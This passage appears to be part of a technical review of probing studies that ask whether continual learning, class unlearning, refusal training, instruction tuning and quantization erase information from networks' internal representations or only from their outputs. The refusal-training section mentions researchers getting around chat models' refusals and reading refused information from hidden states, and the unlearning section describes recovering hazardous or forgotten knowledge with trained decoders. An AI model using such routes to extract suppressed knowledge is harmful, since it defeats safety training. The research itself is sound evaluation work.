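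Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost or Hidden?*, looked for losses finer than whole classes. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites activations as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each number tends to respond to one recurring visual pattern, such as fur or a red object, and Filus and colleagues treat it as a stand-in for a concept. Their procedure had three steps:

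1. Train the autoencoder on the network's activations right after the old task, and note which concepts are often active.
2. Train the network on new tasks, run the old images through it again, and count the concepts that are no longer active.
3. Fit a linear map from the new activations back to the old ones on training images, apply it to test images, and count the concepts that return.

Applying the map recovered many concepts that had seemed deleted. With LwF, on two tasks of 20 classes each, almost none were still missing. Probes from the old network also regained most of their accuracy on the mapped activations, but the recovery was complete only with LwF. With ordinary fine-tuning, it weakened as the network learned more tasks.

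Such a map can undo any invertible linear change, so the shortfall suggests either a nonlinear change or a loss of old features. A simple nonlinear map did not significantly improve the result, which makes loss more plausible.

Filus and colleagues found no concept completely lost, but their definition makes this almost inevitable. They call a concept lost only if it doesn't return and a classifier trained to detect it has an F1 score of zero, meaning it never correctly detects the concept. A classifier that ignored the activations and always answered "present" would score above zero. They also didn't fit a map from a network that had never learned the old task, which might restore many of the same concepts from shared features alone.

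### Why old features fade

Kim, Kim and Sohn (2025), in *Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning*, tried to explain feature forgetting mathematically. They define the *representation discrepancy* at a layer as

D = min_T max_x ‖h_old(x) − T h_new(x)‖

where h_old and h_new are the layer's activations before and after the later tasks, x ranges over the old task's images, and T is any linear map. If D is small, a linear classifier on the new activations can closely imitate any classifier on the old ones, so probe accuracy should change little.

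They prove that D is at most

μ c R (ω² + ω)/(ω² + 1)

R is the length of the longest old activation vector at that layer, μ and c are constants of the old network, and ω measures how far the previous layer's activations have moved relative to their size. If this movement grows in proportion to the number of new tasks, the bound rises, peaks and then settles at μcR. Kim and colleagues take this as a theoretical explanation of why forgetting grows and then levels off.

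The limit isn't evidence that any information survives. Setting T to zero in the definition gives D ≤ R, however much the network has changed. Since μ and c are both at least 1 by definition, the bound converges to a value of at least R, and it would do so even if the new activations contained nothing about the old task.

Their experiments are more informative. They divided CIFAR-100 and ImageNet into 50 tasks and found that probe accuracy on the first task fell over about ten tasks and then stayed within a limited range. Deeper layers lost more accuracy and lost it sooner, and wider networks lost it more slowly. But they measured only the first task, and Hess and colleagues' account already predicts that accuracy on that task will level off because later tasks keep using the shared features.

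Whether a feature changes depends on how the new task uses it. In a simplified linear model, *Putting a Face to Forgetting* shows that a feature the new task never activates gets no gradient and stays the same, unless *weight decay*, a routine shrinking of the weights during training, makes it fade. Features change most when both tasks use them but they point to opposite answers in each.

*Heads collapse, features stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) reports a geometric counterpart to the exclusion result in networks that have undergone neural collapse. The average activations of the current classes span a limited set of directions, which the network uses to tell those classes apart. After a network switched to a new task without replay, the average activations of the old classes soon had almost no component in these directions, like those of classes the network had never learned.

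An old class then remains only in directions that the current training no longer uses. Their theorem implies that each training step multiplies the remaining class average by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of weight decay. With ηλ = 0.00001, for instance, the average would halve in about 69,000 steps. The old classes become harder to separate if the spread within each class doesn't shrink as fast as the average. In their experiments, some separation remained.

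Lanzillotta and colleagues also found that replay with a small store of old images nearly prevents the drop in probe accuracy, while protecting the network's own accuracy takes a much larger store. With so few old images, many different boundaries classify all of them correctly, but most of those boundaries misclassify other images from the same class. This is good evidence that the head is harder to protect than probe accuracy, but weaker evidence that replay preserves memories, since Hess and colleagues found only a small exclusion difference under replay.

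### Which claims survive

Davari and colleagues were right that output accuracy exaggerates the loss of usable features and can hide differences between networks. Every later study that compared a new classifier with the old head found that the new classifier recovered old classes better. Their stronger claim, that the features keep the critical information about a task, doesn't hold for ordinary fine-tuning on Split MiniImageNet. There, the features kept what the tasks had in common but lost nearly all of the advantage gained from training on each task.

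Hess and colleagues are right that features forget "just as catastrophically" as outputs in terms of gains, but this doesn't mean that the two kinds of damage are equally hard to repair. A new head can still use the shared features, so it needs much less learning than a network starting from random weights.

The evidence is less settled for pretrained networks, which begin with broad features from a large dataset. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that these networks lost almost no probe accuracy, even with very little replay. Hess and colleagues started a ResNet-18 from ImageNet weights and found that fine-tuning on the MiniImageNet tasks quickly destroyed much of its initial generality, although the pretraining data had covered nearly the same images. The studies used different datasets and training procedures, and either difference could explain the disagreement. An exclusion baseline that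 starts from the same pretrained weights would show how much of the surviving accuracy comes from pretraining and how much from training on the task.

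## Do unlearning methods remove a class from an image classifier's features?

*Class unlearning* aims to make a trained classifier forget one or more classes while staying accurate on the others. The *forget set* contains all the training images of the classes to forget, and the *retain set* contains the rest of the training data. In *Decoupled Distillation to Erase*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) require the unlearned network to misclassify the forget set and classify the retain set accurately. The usual ideal is a network retrained from scratch on the retain set alone, and they want the unlearned network's outputs to be as close as possible to that network's. Retraining takes a lot of computation, so most methods adjust the existing network instead.

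These requirements concern only the output. Kim, Cha and Kim (2025) warn in *Are We Truly Forgetting?* that output-based tests can create a false sense of security, and they also compare internal representations. Gao and colleagues used linear probes to compare the representations for the same seven methods whose output accuracies they compared. Fine-tuning trains the network only on the retain set. Random labels and SalUn train it on wrong labels for forget-set images, NegGrad+ raises the loss on those images, and SCRUB trains a copy of the network to give different outputs from the original on them. UNSIR damages the network with noise and then repairs it, and SVD removes directions without training.

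### Probe accuracy after unlearning

On CIFAR-10, Gao and colleagues removed each of the ten classes in turn and averaged the results. With random labels, output accuracy on the chosen class fell from 93.98 percent to 0.00, but probe accuracy fell only from 94.02 to 92.49. Growth in the readout gap therefore accounts for almost the entire output drop:

93.98 = 1.53 + 92.45

SalUn gave nearly the same result, with a probe accuracy of 92.57 percent. In one random-label run that targeted the airplane class, output accuracy fell to nearly zero within a few iterations, while probe accuracy stayed high until the end. The run made only three passes through the data, so it doesn't show what much longer training would do to the features.

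### Comparison with a network that never saw the class

High probe accuracy after unlearning looks like memory of the class, but features learned for the other nine classes were enough for a probe on the retrained network to reach 77.35 percent. Training on the class itself added only 94.02 − 77.35 = 16.67 points of probe accuracy, so that is as much as a method can remove before it does worse than retraining. If P_R is the probe accuracy of the retrained network, the share of this gain that a method removes is

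(P₀ − P₁) / (P₀ − P_R)

For random labels, the ratio is 1.53/16.67, or about 9 percent. Gao and colleagues don't report it, but their average accuracies are enough to calculate it. The table lists the ratio for four of their settings.

| Method | Probe accuracy, CIFAR-10, 1 class (%) | Share removed, CIFAR-10, 1 class (%) | CIFAR-10, 3 classes (%) | CIFAR-100, 10 classes (%) | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes (%) |
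|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 92.49 | 9 | 14 | 26 | 23 |
| SalUn | 92.57 | 9 | 16 | 22 | 27 |
| Fine-tuning | 89.71 | 26 | 13 | 9 | 6 |
| UNSIR | 85.29 | 52 | 88 | 55 | 14 |
| SCRUB | 74.79 | 115 | 59 | 60 | 26 |
| NegGrad+ | 67.09 | 162 | 75 | 91 | 32 |
| SVD | 61.80 | 193 | 39 | 12 | 7 |

On the single-class CIFAR-10 test, the methods fall into two groups when compared with a reference network that never saw the class. Random labels and SalUn left nearly everything that training on the class had added. After SCRUB, probe accuracy on the class is 74.79 percent and output accuracy is zero, but the reference network's probe accuracy is slightly higher. The same applies to NegGrad+ and SVD, so high probe accuracy after any of these three methods is no evidence that the network kept features it learned from the class.

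A share above 100 percent means that the method also made the class harder to recognize from features the network would have learned from the other classes anyway, which isn't better forgetting. The exact figures are uncertain, since SCRUB's probe accuracy had a standard deviation of 8 points across the ten classes, about three times its distance from the retrained average. The nearest-class-mean classifier also gives a slightly different ranking. It scored 47.06 percent on the retrained network but 55.30 after SCRUB and 52.00 after NegGrad+, so by this measure neither method quite matched retraining.

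When there were more classes to forget, no method removed the whole gain, and on Tiny-ImageNet none removed even a third of it. So the claim that features persist is too broad for the easiest setting but well supported in the harder ones. In those harder settings, the results for fine-tuning and SVD need to be interpreted separately, because both methods also left output accuracy on the forgotten classes above 50 percent.

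### When retraining doesn't lower probe accuracy

The ratio stops making sense when Gao and colleagues remove one class from CIFAR-100. Probes scored 75.00 percent on the class with the original network and 85.20 percent with the retrained one, so the denominator, the original score minus the retrained score, is −10.20. SCRUB lowers the score to 72.40 percent, which gives a ratio of −25 percent. Random labels raise the score to 79.00 percent, but this comes out as a loss of 39 percent.

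Chance may explain some of this, because the averages cover only five classes with 100 test images each. Another likely reason is that the original network trained on the class's training images and clustered them tightly, while the class's test images remained more spread out. A probe fitted to the tight cluster can miss some of those test images. The retrained network was trained on neither set, so both spread out in the same way, and the probe learns a wider region for the class. That region includes more of the class's test images but also some images of other classes, and accuracy on the class alone doesn't count those errors.

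Pretraining can also make the ratio uninformative. Gao and colleagues tested a vision transformer that started from ImageNet weights. Their probe scored 98.17 percent on a CIFAR-10 class before unlearning and 97.71 percent after retraining without that class. The retrained model started from the same ImageNet weights, so it had already learned from a broad collection of photographs. The 0.46-point difference is too small to show whether an unlearning method removed anything.

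### A study with a lower reference

In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan probed a ResNet-18 after removing one CIFAR-10 class. Their retrained network had a much lower probe accuracy than Gao and colleagues', so removing information about the class could lower a method's score by more. The studies trained their networks and probes differently, so a method's score is meaningful only when compared with the reference from its own study.

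Besides SCRUB and UNSIR, the experiments also covered four other methods. Amnesiac dates from 2021. SSD perturbs the weights most important to the forgotten class. POUR-P projects the last-layer activations and leaves earlier layers unchanged, while POUR-D, a related method, trains the network. After each of the six methods, output accuracy on the forgotten class was at most 0.02 percent.

| Network | Probe accuracy, forgotten class (%) | Probe accuracy, retained classes (%) |
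|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.20 | 98.11 |
| Retrained | 45.14 | 98.26 |
| SCRUB | 46.02 | 98.08 |
| UNSIR | 54.18 | 23.91 |
| SSD | 70.24 | 97.37 |
| POUR-D | 70.24 | 96.50 |
| Amnesiac | 74.68 | 97.45 |
| POUR-P | 83.38 | 98.10 |

The evidence here that features survived is strong for four methods. For example, Amnesiac removed about 44 percent of the gain from training on the class, and POUR-P removed 28 percent, even though it works directly on the probe's input activations. Its projection evidently left other directions that a new classifier can use to recognize the class.

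In Yong and colleagues' version, UNSIR came fairly close to the reference on the forgotten class but badly damaged the network's features for the other classes. Probe accuracy on the retained classes fell to 23.91 percent, less than half the probe accuracy on the forgotten class. A table that listed only the forgotten class would make this general damage look like successful unlearning. Gao and colleagues' version of UNSIR kept probe accuracy on the retained classes at 89.71 percent. It used a learning rate of 0.00005, compared with 0.02 in the damaging phase of Yong and colleagues' version.

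In a third study, SCRUB again nearly matched the retrained network. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, probed Swin-T networks, a type of vision transformer, after removing each CIFAR-10 class in turn. Probe accuracy averaged over the ten classes was 66.1 percent after SCRUB and 65.7 percent after retraining. Accuracy for the retrained networks ranged from 46.6 percent for cats to 78.8 percent for cars, so an unlearning method has to be compared with a network retrained without the same class.

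SCRUB doesn't succeed in every setting. When Yong and colleagues applied it to a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, the network's own head still correctly classified 67.77 percent of the forgotten class's images.

### Similar probe accuracy, different activations

Yong and colleagues nevertheless conclude that SCRUB's features differ from those of a retrained network. One of their measures is centered kernel alignment (CKA), the similarity index mentioned earlier. Let X and Y hold two networks' activations for the same images, with one row per image and the average of each column subtracted. Then

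CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖)

Each entry of XXᵀ is the dot product of two images' activations, so the matrix records which images the first network represents as similar. YYᵀ does the same for the second network. The numerator multiplies matching entries and adds up the products, and the denominator corrects for the overall size of each matrix. CKA is therefore the cosine similarity of the two matrices. Stretching the activations along one direction changes CKA but not the accuracy of a refit probe, so two networks can have equal probe accuracy but low CKA.

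On images of the forgotten class, a held-out retrained network had an average CKA of 0.800 with the ten other retrained networks. The original network's value was 0.580, and SCRUB lowered it to 0.517. By this measure, SCRUB moved the activations further from those of the retrained networks.

This is consistent with the probe results. Yong and colleagues calculated the index from images of the forgotten class alone, and subtracting the column averages removes the position of that class as a whole. This leaves only the differences among images in the class, such as between one airplane and another. The index can therefore be low even if the class is exactly as hard to distinguish from other classes as it is after retraining.

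The second measure compares how unlearning and retraining change the network's average activation vector for a set of images. It subtracts the original network's average from the unlearned network's and from a retrained network's, then takes the cosine between the two differences. SCRUB scored 0.925 on the forgotten class but −0.280 on the retained classes. A held-out retrained network scored 0.956 on the forgotten class and 0.543 on the retained classes.

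The high cosine for the forgotten class partly reflects the fact that both changes start from the same point. If the original, unlearned and retrained averages were mutually perpendicular vectors of equal length, the cosine would be 0.5 even though the unlearned and retrained averages had nothing in common. The negative cosine for the retained classes is more informative. SCRUB also moved the average for those classes about 4.6 times as far as retraining did. Probe accuracy on them was still 98.08 percent, so the movement barely affected their separability. A shift shared by all retained images would move the average without making the classes harder to separate.

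Random variation between training runs can't explain these differences. Yong and colleagues used ten retrained networks to estimate the normal range of six measures, including CKA and direction of change. The network unlearned with SCRUB fell outside the range on all six, while a held-out retrained network fell inside it on five, with an inconclusive result on the sixth. SCRUB therefore doesn't reproduce retraining, but none of the six measures shows that it preserved knowledge of the class.

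### Relearning as a cross-check

Training a probe uses labels for every training image and changes only the head, whereas someone trying to restore a forgotten class may have only a few images but can train the whole network. Yong and colleagues simulated this by fine-tuning networks on five images from the forget set and counting the passes until the networks recognized at least 90 percent of the class's test images.

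| Network | Runs that reached 90% | Passes needed | Accuracy on retained classes at that point (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 35.89–57.71 |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79.07–82.63 |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 76.79–78.01 |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0 |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | not reached | not applicable |

The networks unlearned with SSD and POUR-D recovered the class sooner than the retrained networks and lost less of their other knowledge. This fits their higher probe accuracy and suggests that the surviving features are useful in practice to someone with very few images.

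SCRUB's recovery in four or five passes is little evidence that the network recognized the forgotten class, because by then it classified none of the retained images correctly. A network that gave every image the forgotten class's label would get the same result without recognizing anything. Amnesiac's probe accuracy was higher than SSD's, but the allowed training on five images never restored the class. So a linear probe trained on thousands of labeled images can detect information that is hard to recover from only a few.

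Dehghani and colleagues went further and tried to restore a class with no real images at all. Their procedure needs only the unlearned network and the identity of the missing class:

1. Draw random activation vectors and let the existing head classify them.
2. For each retained class, keep the vectors that the head classifies most confidently, with their labels. Relabel the least confident ones as the forgotten class.
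3. Train the head on these vectors, and test it on real images.

With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this raised a retrained network's average accuracy on the class it had never seen from zero to 32.72 percent. Recovered accuracy alone doesn't prove that a network retained information about the class, so Dehghani and colleagues subtract the retrained network's recovery score for the same class before drawing conclusions.

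Their results broadly agree with those from Gao and colleagues' probes. Accuracy on the forgotten class was 33.18 percent after SCRUB and 23.07 percent after NegGrad+, but 71.57 percent after random labels and 80.92 percent after SalUn. On CIFAR-100, SCRUB no longer closely matched retraining, with accuracy of 75.00 percent after SCRUB and 46.70 percent after retraining.

Bad Teacher, which trains the network to imitate an incompetent one on the forget set, has the highest average on CIFAR-10, 96.24 percent. This score may overstate how well the class survived compared with other methods. Imitating an incompetent network probably lowers the head's confidence on forgotten images, and the procedure assigns the forgotten label to the images on which confidence is low. The score can therefore depend on where a method puts the class's activations as well as on how distinct they remain.

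### Forcing the features to change

Most methods can satisfy an output test by changing the head, as the experiments that trained only the head made clear. Gao and colleagues tried to block this route with a *class-mean-features* (CMF) classifier. At the start of each pass through the data, it replaces the head's weight vector for class k with

w_k = (μ_k − μ̄) / ‖μ_k − μ̄‖

where μ_k is the current average activation vector for the class and μ̄ is the average of all the class means. The head then stays fixed while the unlearning method trains the earlier layers. After each pass, the procedure computes new means and rebuilds the head. The forgotten class's weight vector always points toward its current mean, so training can't turn it away. To lower accuracy on the class, the method has to change the features.

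The table shows results for one forgotten class on CIFAR-10, where the retrained network's probe accuracy was 77.35 percent.

| Method | Probe accuracy, ordinary head (%) | Probe accuracy, CMF head (%) | Output accuracy, CMF head (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 92.49 | 85.71 | 80.70 |
| SalUn | 92.57 | 84.68 | 78.07 |
| NegGrad+ | 67.09 | 68.02 | 54.50 |
| SCRUB | 74.79 | 60.68 | 33.78 |
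| UNSIR | 85.29 | 31.16 | 12.91 |

Output accuracy no longer makes the networks look as if they have forgotten more than they have. For random labels and SalUn, it is now fairly close to probe accuracy, and both measures show that these methods barely removed the class. A developer who also wanted zero output accuracy could get it by lowering the class's bias, but that would again hide the class without removing it.

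Gao and colleagues tested CMF versions of five methods on six combinations of dataset and number of classes. The CMF version had lower probe accuracy on forgotten classes than the retrained network in 19 of the 30 cases, and only UNSIR's was lower in all six combinations. These results don't support the paper's statement that the CMF versions are consistently lower.

Some of the improvement may also come from higher learning rates. On CIFAR-10, random labels and SalUn used a learning rate 20 times higher with the CMF head than without it, and SCRUB used one 50 times higher. NegGrad+ and UNSIR kept the same learning rate, which makes them the fairest comparisons. The CMF head didn't help NegGrad+ in this setting, but it lowered UNSIR's probe accuracy by 54 points, while probe accuracy on the retained classes rose from 89.71 to 91.63 percent. So for UNSIR, fixing the head seems to make the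 training change the features.

### How low should probe accuracy go?

UNSIR with a CMF head ended 46 points below the retrained network, and whether this is an improvement depends on the target. One possible target is for a new probe to do no better than chance, which is 10 percent on CIFAR-10. *Graph Propagated Projection Unlearning* (2026) reports reaching about 10 percent on CIFAR-10 and 1 percent on CIFAR-100 by projecting away the directions associated with the class. *SCOPE* (2026) also treats a probe's failure to recover the class as the main standard for deletion, and it analyzes how much this damages the retained classes.

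The other answer is that probe accuracy should match the retrained network's. *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) takes this view in a setting where several parties hold different parts of the data. Because visual features naturally separate classes, the paper counts only probe accuracy above the retrained baseline as a sign that the model retains information about the forgotten class.

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) separate two goals in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*. *Untraining* removes the effect of particular training examples, so the ideal result is a network retrained without them. *Unlearning*, in their narrower sense, removes a whole concept or behavior, even if the forget set contains only some examples of it, so the ideal result is a network retrained without any examples of the concept. In class unlearning, the forget set normally contains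 every training image of the class, so the two ideals are the same network. They differ if the model's pretraining data included the class, because retraining only on the retain set leaves the effects of pretraining in place.

If someone wants their data's influence removed, the right target is a network retrained without their images, because none of its probe accuracy comes from those images. Pushing probe accuracy below that network's level means damaging features learned legitimately from other classes. It could also reveal which class the developer removed, because a probe would do unusually poorly on that class even though the features are otherwise good.

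A developer who wants to prevent anyone from recognizing a class has a reason to push probe accuracy on it below the retrained network's, because an attacker can use features learned from other classes just as well. The loss of probe accuracy on the retained classes varies. UNSIR with a CMF head lost about 2.4 points on them compared with the original CIFAR-10 network. In the pretrained vision transformer, NegGrad+ with a CMF head lowered probe accuracy on the forgotten class to 55.61 percent, far below the retrained network's 97.71, and lost about 4.4 points on the retained classes. Neither loss figure includes the possible loss of features that would have helped with new tasks. The protection is also limited because an attacker with enough labelled images to fit a probe could fit one to a different public network.

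Using the retrained target requires retraining a model, which Gao and colleagues say takes significant compute. This is practical on small benchmarks. Yong and colleagues trained all ten of their CIFAR-10 reference networks in less than an hour on a single A100 GPU and reused them for every method. They acknowledge that retraining a large pretrained model from scratch may take too much compute. If the material to forget appeared only in a later fine-tuning stage, they suggest repeating that stage without it, but this gives no reference for material learned in pretraining.

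## What has the test shown in language models?

Studies of language models rarely run the full test with two last-layer probes. Some train probes at every layer and report the best one, and some train a new output head that writes whole answers. Others apply the model's existing head or measure how highly the model ranks the right answer. Few include a reference model. The evidence is therefore stronger for some interventions than for others.

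### Unlearning

In 2024, Nathaniel Li, Alexander Pan and colleagues introduced the WMDP benchmark and the unlearning method RMU, and ran an early check of RMU with linear probes. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. RMU moves a model's hidden states on hazardous text away from their original values at chosen layers, and is designed to preserve the model's performance on other text. The researchers trained linear probes on intermediate layers to choose the right option. According to Reisizadeh and colleagues, RMU performed well under these probes across layers, so it seemed to have damaged the representations as well as the output.

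Reisizadeh and colleagues think this test is too easy to pass. A model can fail a multiple-choice question after a small change in how a few tokens rank at one position, even if its hidden states still contain the whole answer. They therefore trained a *generative decoder* for each layer:

1. Freeze the unlearned model and copy its output head.
2. Train the copy to predict each token of the forgotten answers from one layer's hidden states, using 80 percent of the questions.
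3. Use the trained copy to write answers to the other 20 percent, and feed each token it picks back into the frozen model.

Each decoder is still a linear map, so it amounts to a linear probe with the whole vocabulary as its classes.

On TOFU's invented authors, the decoders recovered more from a small Llama model's hidden states than its output revealed, for almost every unlearning method. On MUSE-News, which tests memory of news articles, three methods had cut a Llama 2 model's verbatim recall from 56.3 to 0.3 or less, but decoders at several layers still reproduced significant parts of the text. The ranking of the methods reversed on WMDP's biology questions when they were rewritten without answer options. A Zephyr model unlearned with RMU had the lowest multiple-choice accuracy, 31.2 percent, compared with 41.6 and 42.5 after two other methods, but the decoders recovered more from it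 than from either of the others.

One MUSE question asks what year a friend hosted Elton John and David Furnish's stag party, and the correct answer is 2005. After unlearning with NPO, SAM and SimNPO, Llama 2 7B answered 2004, 2001 and 2000 respectively. Decoders at layer 28 gave 2005 for all three models. Layer 28 is three layers before the last, layer 31, so a check of only the final output would have missed that the correct answer was still readable inside the model.

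In this example, the answers at layer 28 come from trained decoders and those at layer 31 come from the model's existing head, so the readout differs as well as the layer. If a decoder trained at layer 31 also gave 2005, the head would be at fault. Otherwise, the last three layers would have lost the answer or made it harder to decode. Across all the MUSE questions, trained decoders at the final layers outperformed the output of every unlearned model, which suggests that the existing head causes at least part of the failure.

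Some of that advantage may come from the decoders' own training. The TOFU test has 400 questions about 20 authors, and Reisizadeh and colleagues describe splitting it by question rather than by author. If the split was random, a decoder would train on about 16 of each author's 20 questions, and those answers could help it with the other four. The decoder is large enough to store them, since the output head of this Llama model has about 263 million weights. Separately, a model could give the right year for the stag party question without having seen the article, because newspapers widely covered John and Furnish's civil partnership in December 2005.

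Comparison with a reference model would measure both effects. For TOFU, the reference would be a model fine-tuned on all the authors except those in the forget set, with decoders trained in the same way. Reisizadeh and colleagues compare the unlearned models only with the original model, so their results show that a new head can produce forgotten answers, but not how much this depends on the model's earlier training on those answers.

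The paper also introduces PARS, which trains models to resist the decoders by adding a penalty whenever decoders at four chosen layers can predict the forgotten text. After 75 steps of retraining on part of the forgotten MUSE material, verbatim recall returned to 41.3 in the SAM model but only to 26.8 in the PARS model. That is 35 percent lower, not the 61 percent the paper states. On TOFU, the PARS and NPO models both returned to 20.4, so training against the decoders gave no advantage in the final score.

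*Probe-Geometry Alignment* comes closer to the standard test. Its linear probes, tested on texts left out of their training, distinguish texts that Pythia-70M has memorized, such as a software license, from paraphrases that it hasn't. At the last layer, probe accuracy was 0.929 before unlearning. It was still 0.929 after three unlearning methods, including gradient ascent, even though gradient ascent had lowered the average log-probability of the memorized text by 62 nats per token. After a fourth method, RMU, accuracy was 0.857.

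These numbers are weak evidence of memory, even though they look like pure output damage. Gradient ascent had also raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text from 191 to 10,199, so the model could barely predict text at all, yet the probe's accuracy didn't change. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the 95th percentile of the best score across five depths was still 0.929. A Pythia model with random weights also produced more than half of the pretrained model's average signal, so much of what the probe detects doesn't depend on training.

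A smaller experiment in the same paper gives a clearer result because it includes a reference model. The researchers took a small transformer that had memorized nine secrets (the student) and trained it to imitate one that had never seen them (the teacher). The student's probability of reciting the secrets fell to 0.000026, and its perplexity on other text nearly matched the teacher's. A probe still scored 0.922 on the student, compared with 0.661 at the teacher's best layer. Features that any such model would learn can't explain this difference, so the training hid the memory without removing it from the activations.

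*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* recovered forgotten facts without a trained probe. The researchers measured the average change that unlearning made to a model's hidden states for one group of invented authors, then subtracted it from the hidden states of a model that had unlearned a different group. This restored about 50 percent of the forgotten knowledge in a Qwen model and 90 percent in a Gemma model. A single vector calculated from the first group can't supply the right answers about the second, so those facts must have survived somewhere in the model. The percentages are upper limits, because the researchers chose the strength of the correction using the same forgotten questions they tested it on.

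### Refusal training

After refusal training, a model may refuse to give information it could otherwise produce. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, tested whether such information can be read from the hidden states of three chat models. They used numerical estimates about countries, occupations, political figures and invented names, which the models often refuse to give. They obtained the estimates by getting around the refusals, then trained linear regression probes to predict them from hidden states recorded in a neutral context, where nobody had asked for the information.

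The reported correlations are between predicted and actual estimates on held-out items, at the best layer. For one disputed statistic about countries, the correlation was above 0.8 in all three models. For occupations, correlations in Gemma-2 9B were mostly around 0.7, and some were above 0.9. The two smaller models did significantly worse, though many of their correlations were around 0.6. A correlation of 0.7 means the probe accounts for about half of the variation in the estimates.

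The labels are the models' own answers, and many of the questions have no reliable true answer. The probes therefore show that a model's estimates are predictable, not that the estimates are correct. They also don't show that the model had already computed the estimates. For example, if its estimates about a country depend largely on the country's wealth, a probe could predict them from a representation of wealth alone.

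Shrivastava and Holtzman also trained probes on the corresponding base models, which have had no refusal training, and applied them unchanged to the chat models. For many attributes, these probes predicted the chat models' estimates about as well as probes trained on the chat models themselves. This is good evidence that further training preserved those representations. The base-model probes often did much worse for political figures and invented names. Those representations may have moved, or they may have been weak to begin with, since the probes trained on the chat models also did poorly in many of the same cases.

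The study supports the narrow conclusion that a refusal is poor evidence that the information is missing from the hidden states. None of these figures is a readout gap, because a refusal rate and a correlation are on different scales.

### Instruction tuning

Training a base model to follow requests, called instruction tuning, should make it more useful but can lower its accuracy on particular tasks. In *Encoded but Not Decoded*, Lu, Wang and Huang (2026) studied one such task, in which the model must work out who performs an action. In "John told Mary to leave", Mary is the one who leaves (*object control*). In "John promised Mary to leave", it is John (*subject control*). Always choosing the noun nearest to "to leave" gives the right answer only in the first sentence.

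The test has 48 sentences in English, Chinese and German, half of each type. Lu and colleagues compared three measurements, each a choice between two nouns:

- *Output accuracy* averages two question formats, in which the model's probabilities decide between the candidate answers.
- *LM-head readout* uses the hidden states for the sentence, without a question, and reports the best layer.
- *Probe accuracy* comes from a linear probe on the states at the nouns and the verb, and reports the best combination of layer and positions.

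Across seven models, the probe always did at least as well as the LM-head readout, which always did at least as well as the output. The method favors this order because the output score is an average over two formats, while each of the other scores is the best of many and so is inflated by chance.

Lu and colleagues tested five models before and after instruction tuning. The table shows accuracies in percent and how much the gap grew in percentage points.

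| Model | Output accuracy | Best probe accuracy | Growth of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.4 → 51.0 | 93.8 → 83.3 | −2.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.8 → 77.1 | 98.6 → 95.8 | −9.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 57.3 → 51.0 | 81.2 → 62.5 | −12.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70.8 → 70.8 | 95.8 → 75.0 | −20.8 |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 56.2 → 46.9 | 60.4 → 66.7 | +15.6 |

Lu and colleagues emphasize Qwen3-0.6B, where output accuracy fell by 14.1 percent and probe accuracy by 11.2 percent of their original values. They conclude that instruction tuning mainly affects how the model uses information. In Llama-3.2-1B, however, probe accuracy fell more (23.0 percent) than output accuracy (11.0 percent).

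Whether the probe or the output lost more depends on the scale. In percentage points, the probe lost more in both models. As a share of the advantage over guessing, which would get half the answers right, the output lost more in both. Qwen3-0.6B's output lost almost nine tenths of its small advantage, compared with about a quarter for the probe. Its output drop comes from only 8 of 96 answers and its probe drop from 5 of 48, so neither ranking is reliable. The table better supports a different pattern, in which probe accuracy fell and the gap narrowed in four of the five models. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that instruction tuning can reshape "deployment, not encoding".

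The probes may also have learned a shortcut. All eight German subject-control sentences use the same verb, so a probe can get them right by recognizing that verb. Lu and colleagues checked for this by training probes without any of the sentences that use a given verb, then testing them on those sentences. Accuracy on subject control fell by at least 30 points in each of the six smaller models. This undermines their largest gap between probe and model, where a probe reached 90.3 percent on subject control and the tuned Qwen3-0.6B answered 25.0 percent of the questions correctly.

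The exception was the tuned version of Qwen3-14B, where the probe seems to read the grammatical relation. With one choice of positions, the probe's accuracy on subject control fell only from 95.8 to 94.4 percent when the verb was new. The gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's own depends heavily on how the question is asked. When the model had to choose between two paraphrases, it got 58.3 percent of the subject-control sentences right, which on its own would suggest that the model fails to use information it has. But in another test, Lu and colleagues presented the options in both orders and averaged the results, and the model's accuracy was 93.8 percent in one format and 95.8 in another, about the same as the probe's.

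A further experiment suggests that tuning changes where the model can use the information. Lu and colleagues copied hidden states from one sentence into another and measured how often this corrected a wrong answer. In the base version of Qwen3-0.6B, copying worked best at layers 18 to 20, and the best probe was at layer 18. In the tuned version, copying worked best at layer 26, ten layers after the best probe. The tuned 14B model showed the same delay, but the study included no base version for comparison.

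### Quantization

Storing a model's weights with fewer bits adds a small error to each weight. At four bits, these errors often do little harm. In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) rounded the weights of Qwen3-32B to a four-bit format but left the output head at higher precision. Average accuracy on six benchmarks fell by only 0.43 points, mostly because of a 2.37-point drop on one of them.

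The researchers measured how far rounding the weights had moved the activations, without training probes. Just before the head, the vectors had turned by an average of about 12 degrees. Two effects limit the damage. First, the error each layer adds tends to point against the error from earlier layers and partly cancels it. Over the first 48 of 64 layers, this offset about half of what the new errors would have contributed. Second, the geometry of the head protects the scores of the highest-ranked tokens more than those of other tokens. The cancellation develops during training, since the final error was 5.5 times larger in a model with random weights, even though rounding changed its weights by about the same proportion.

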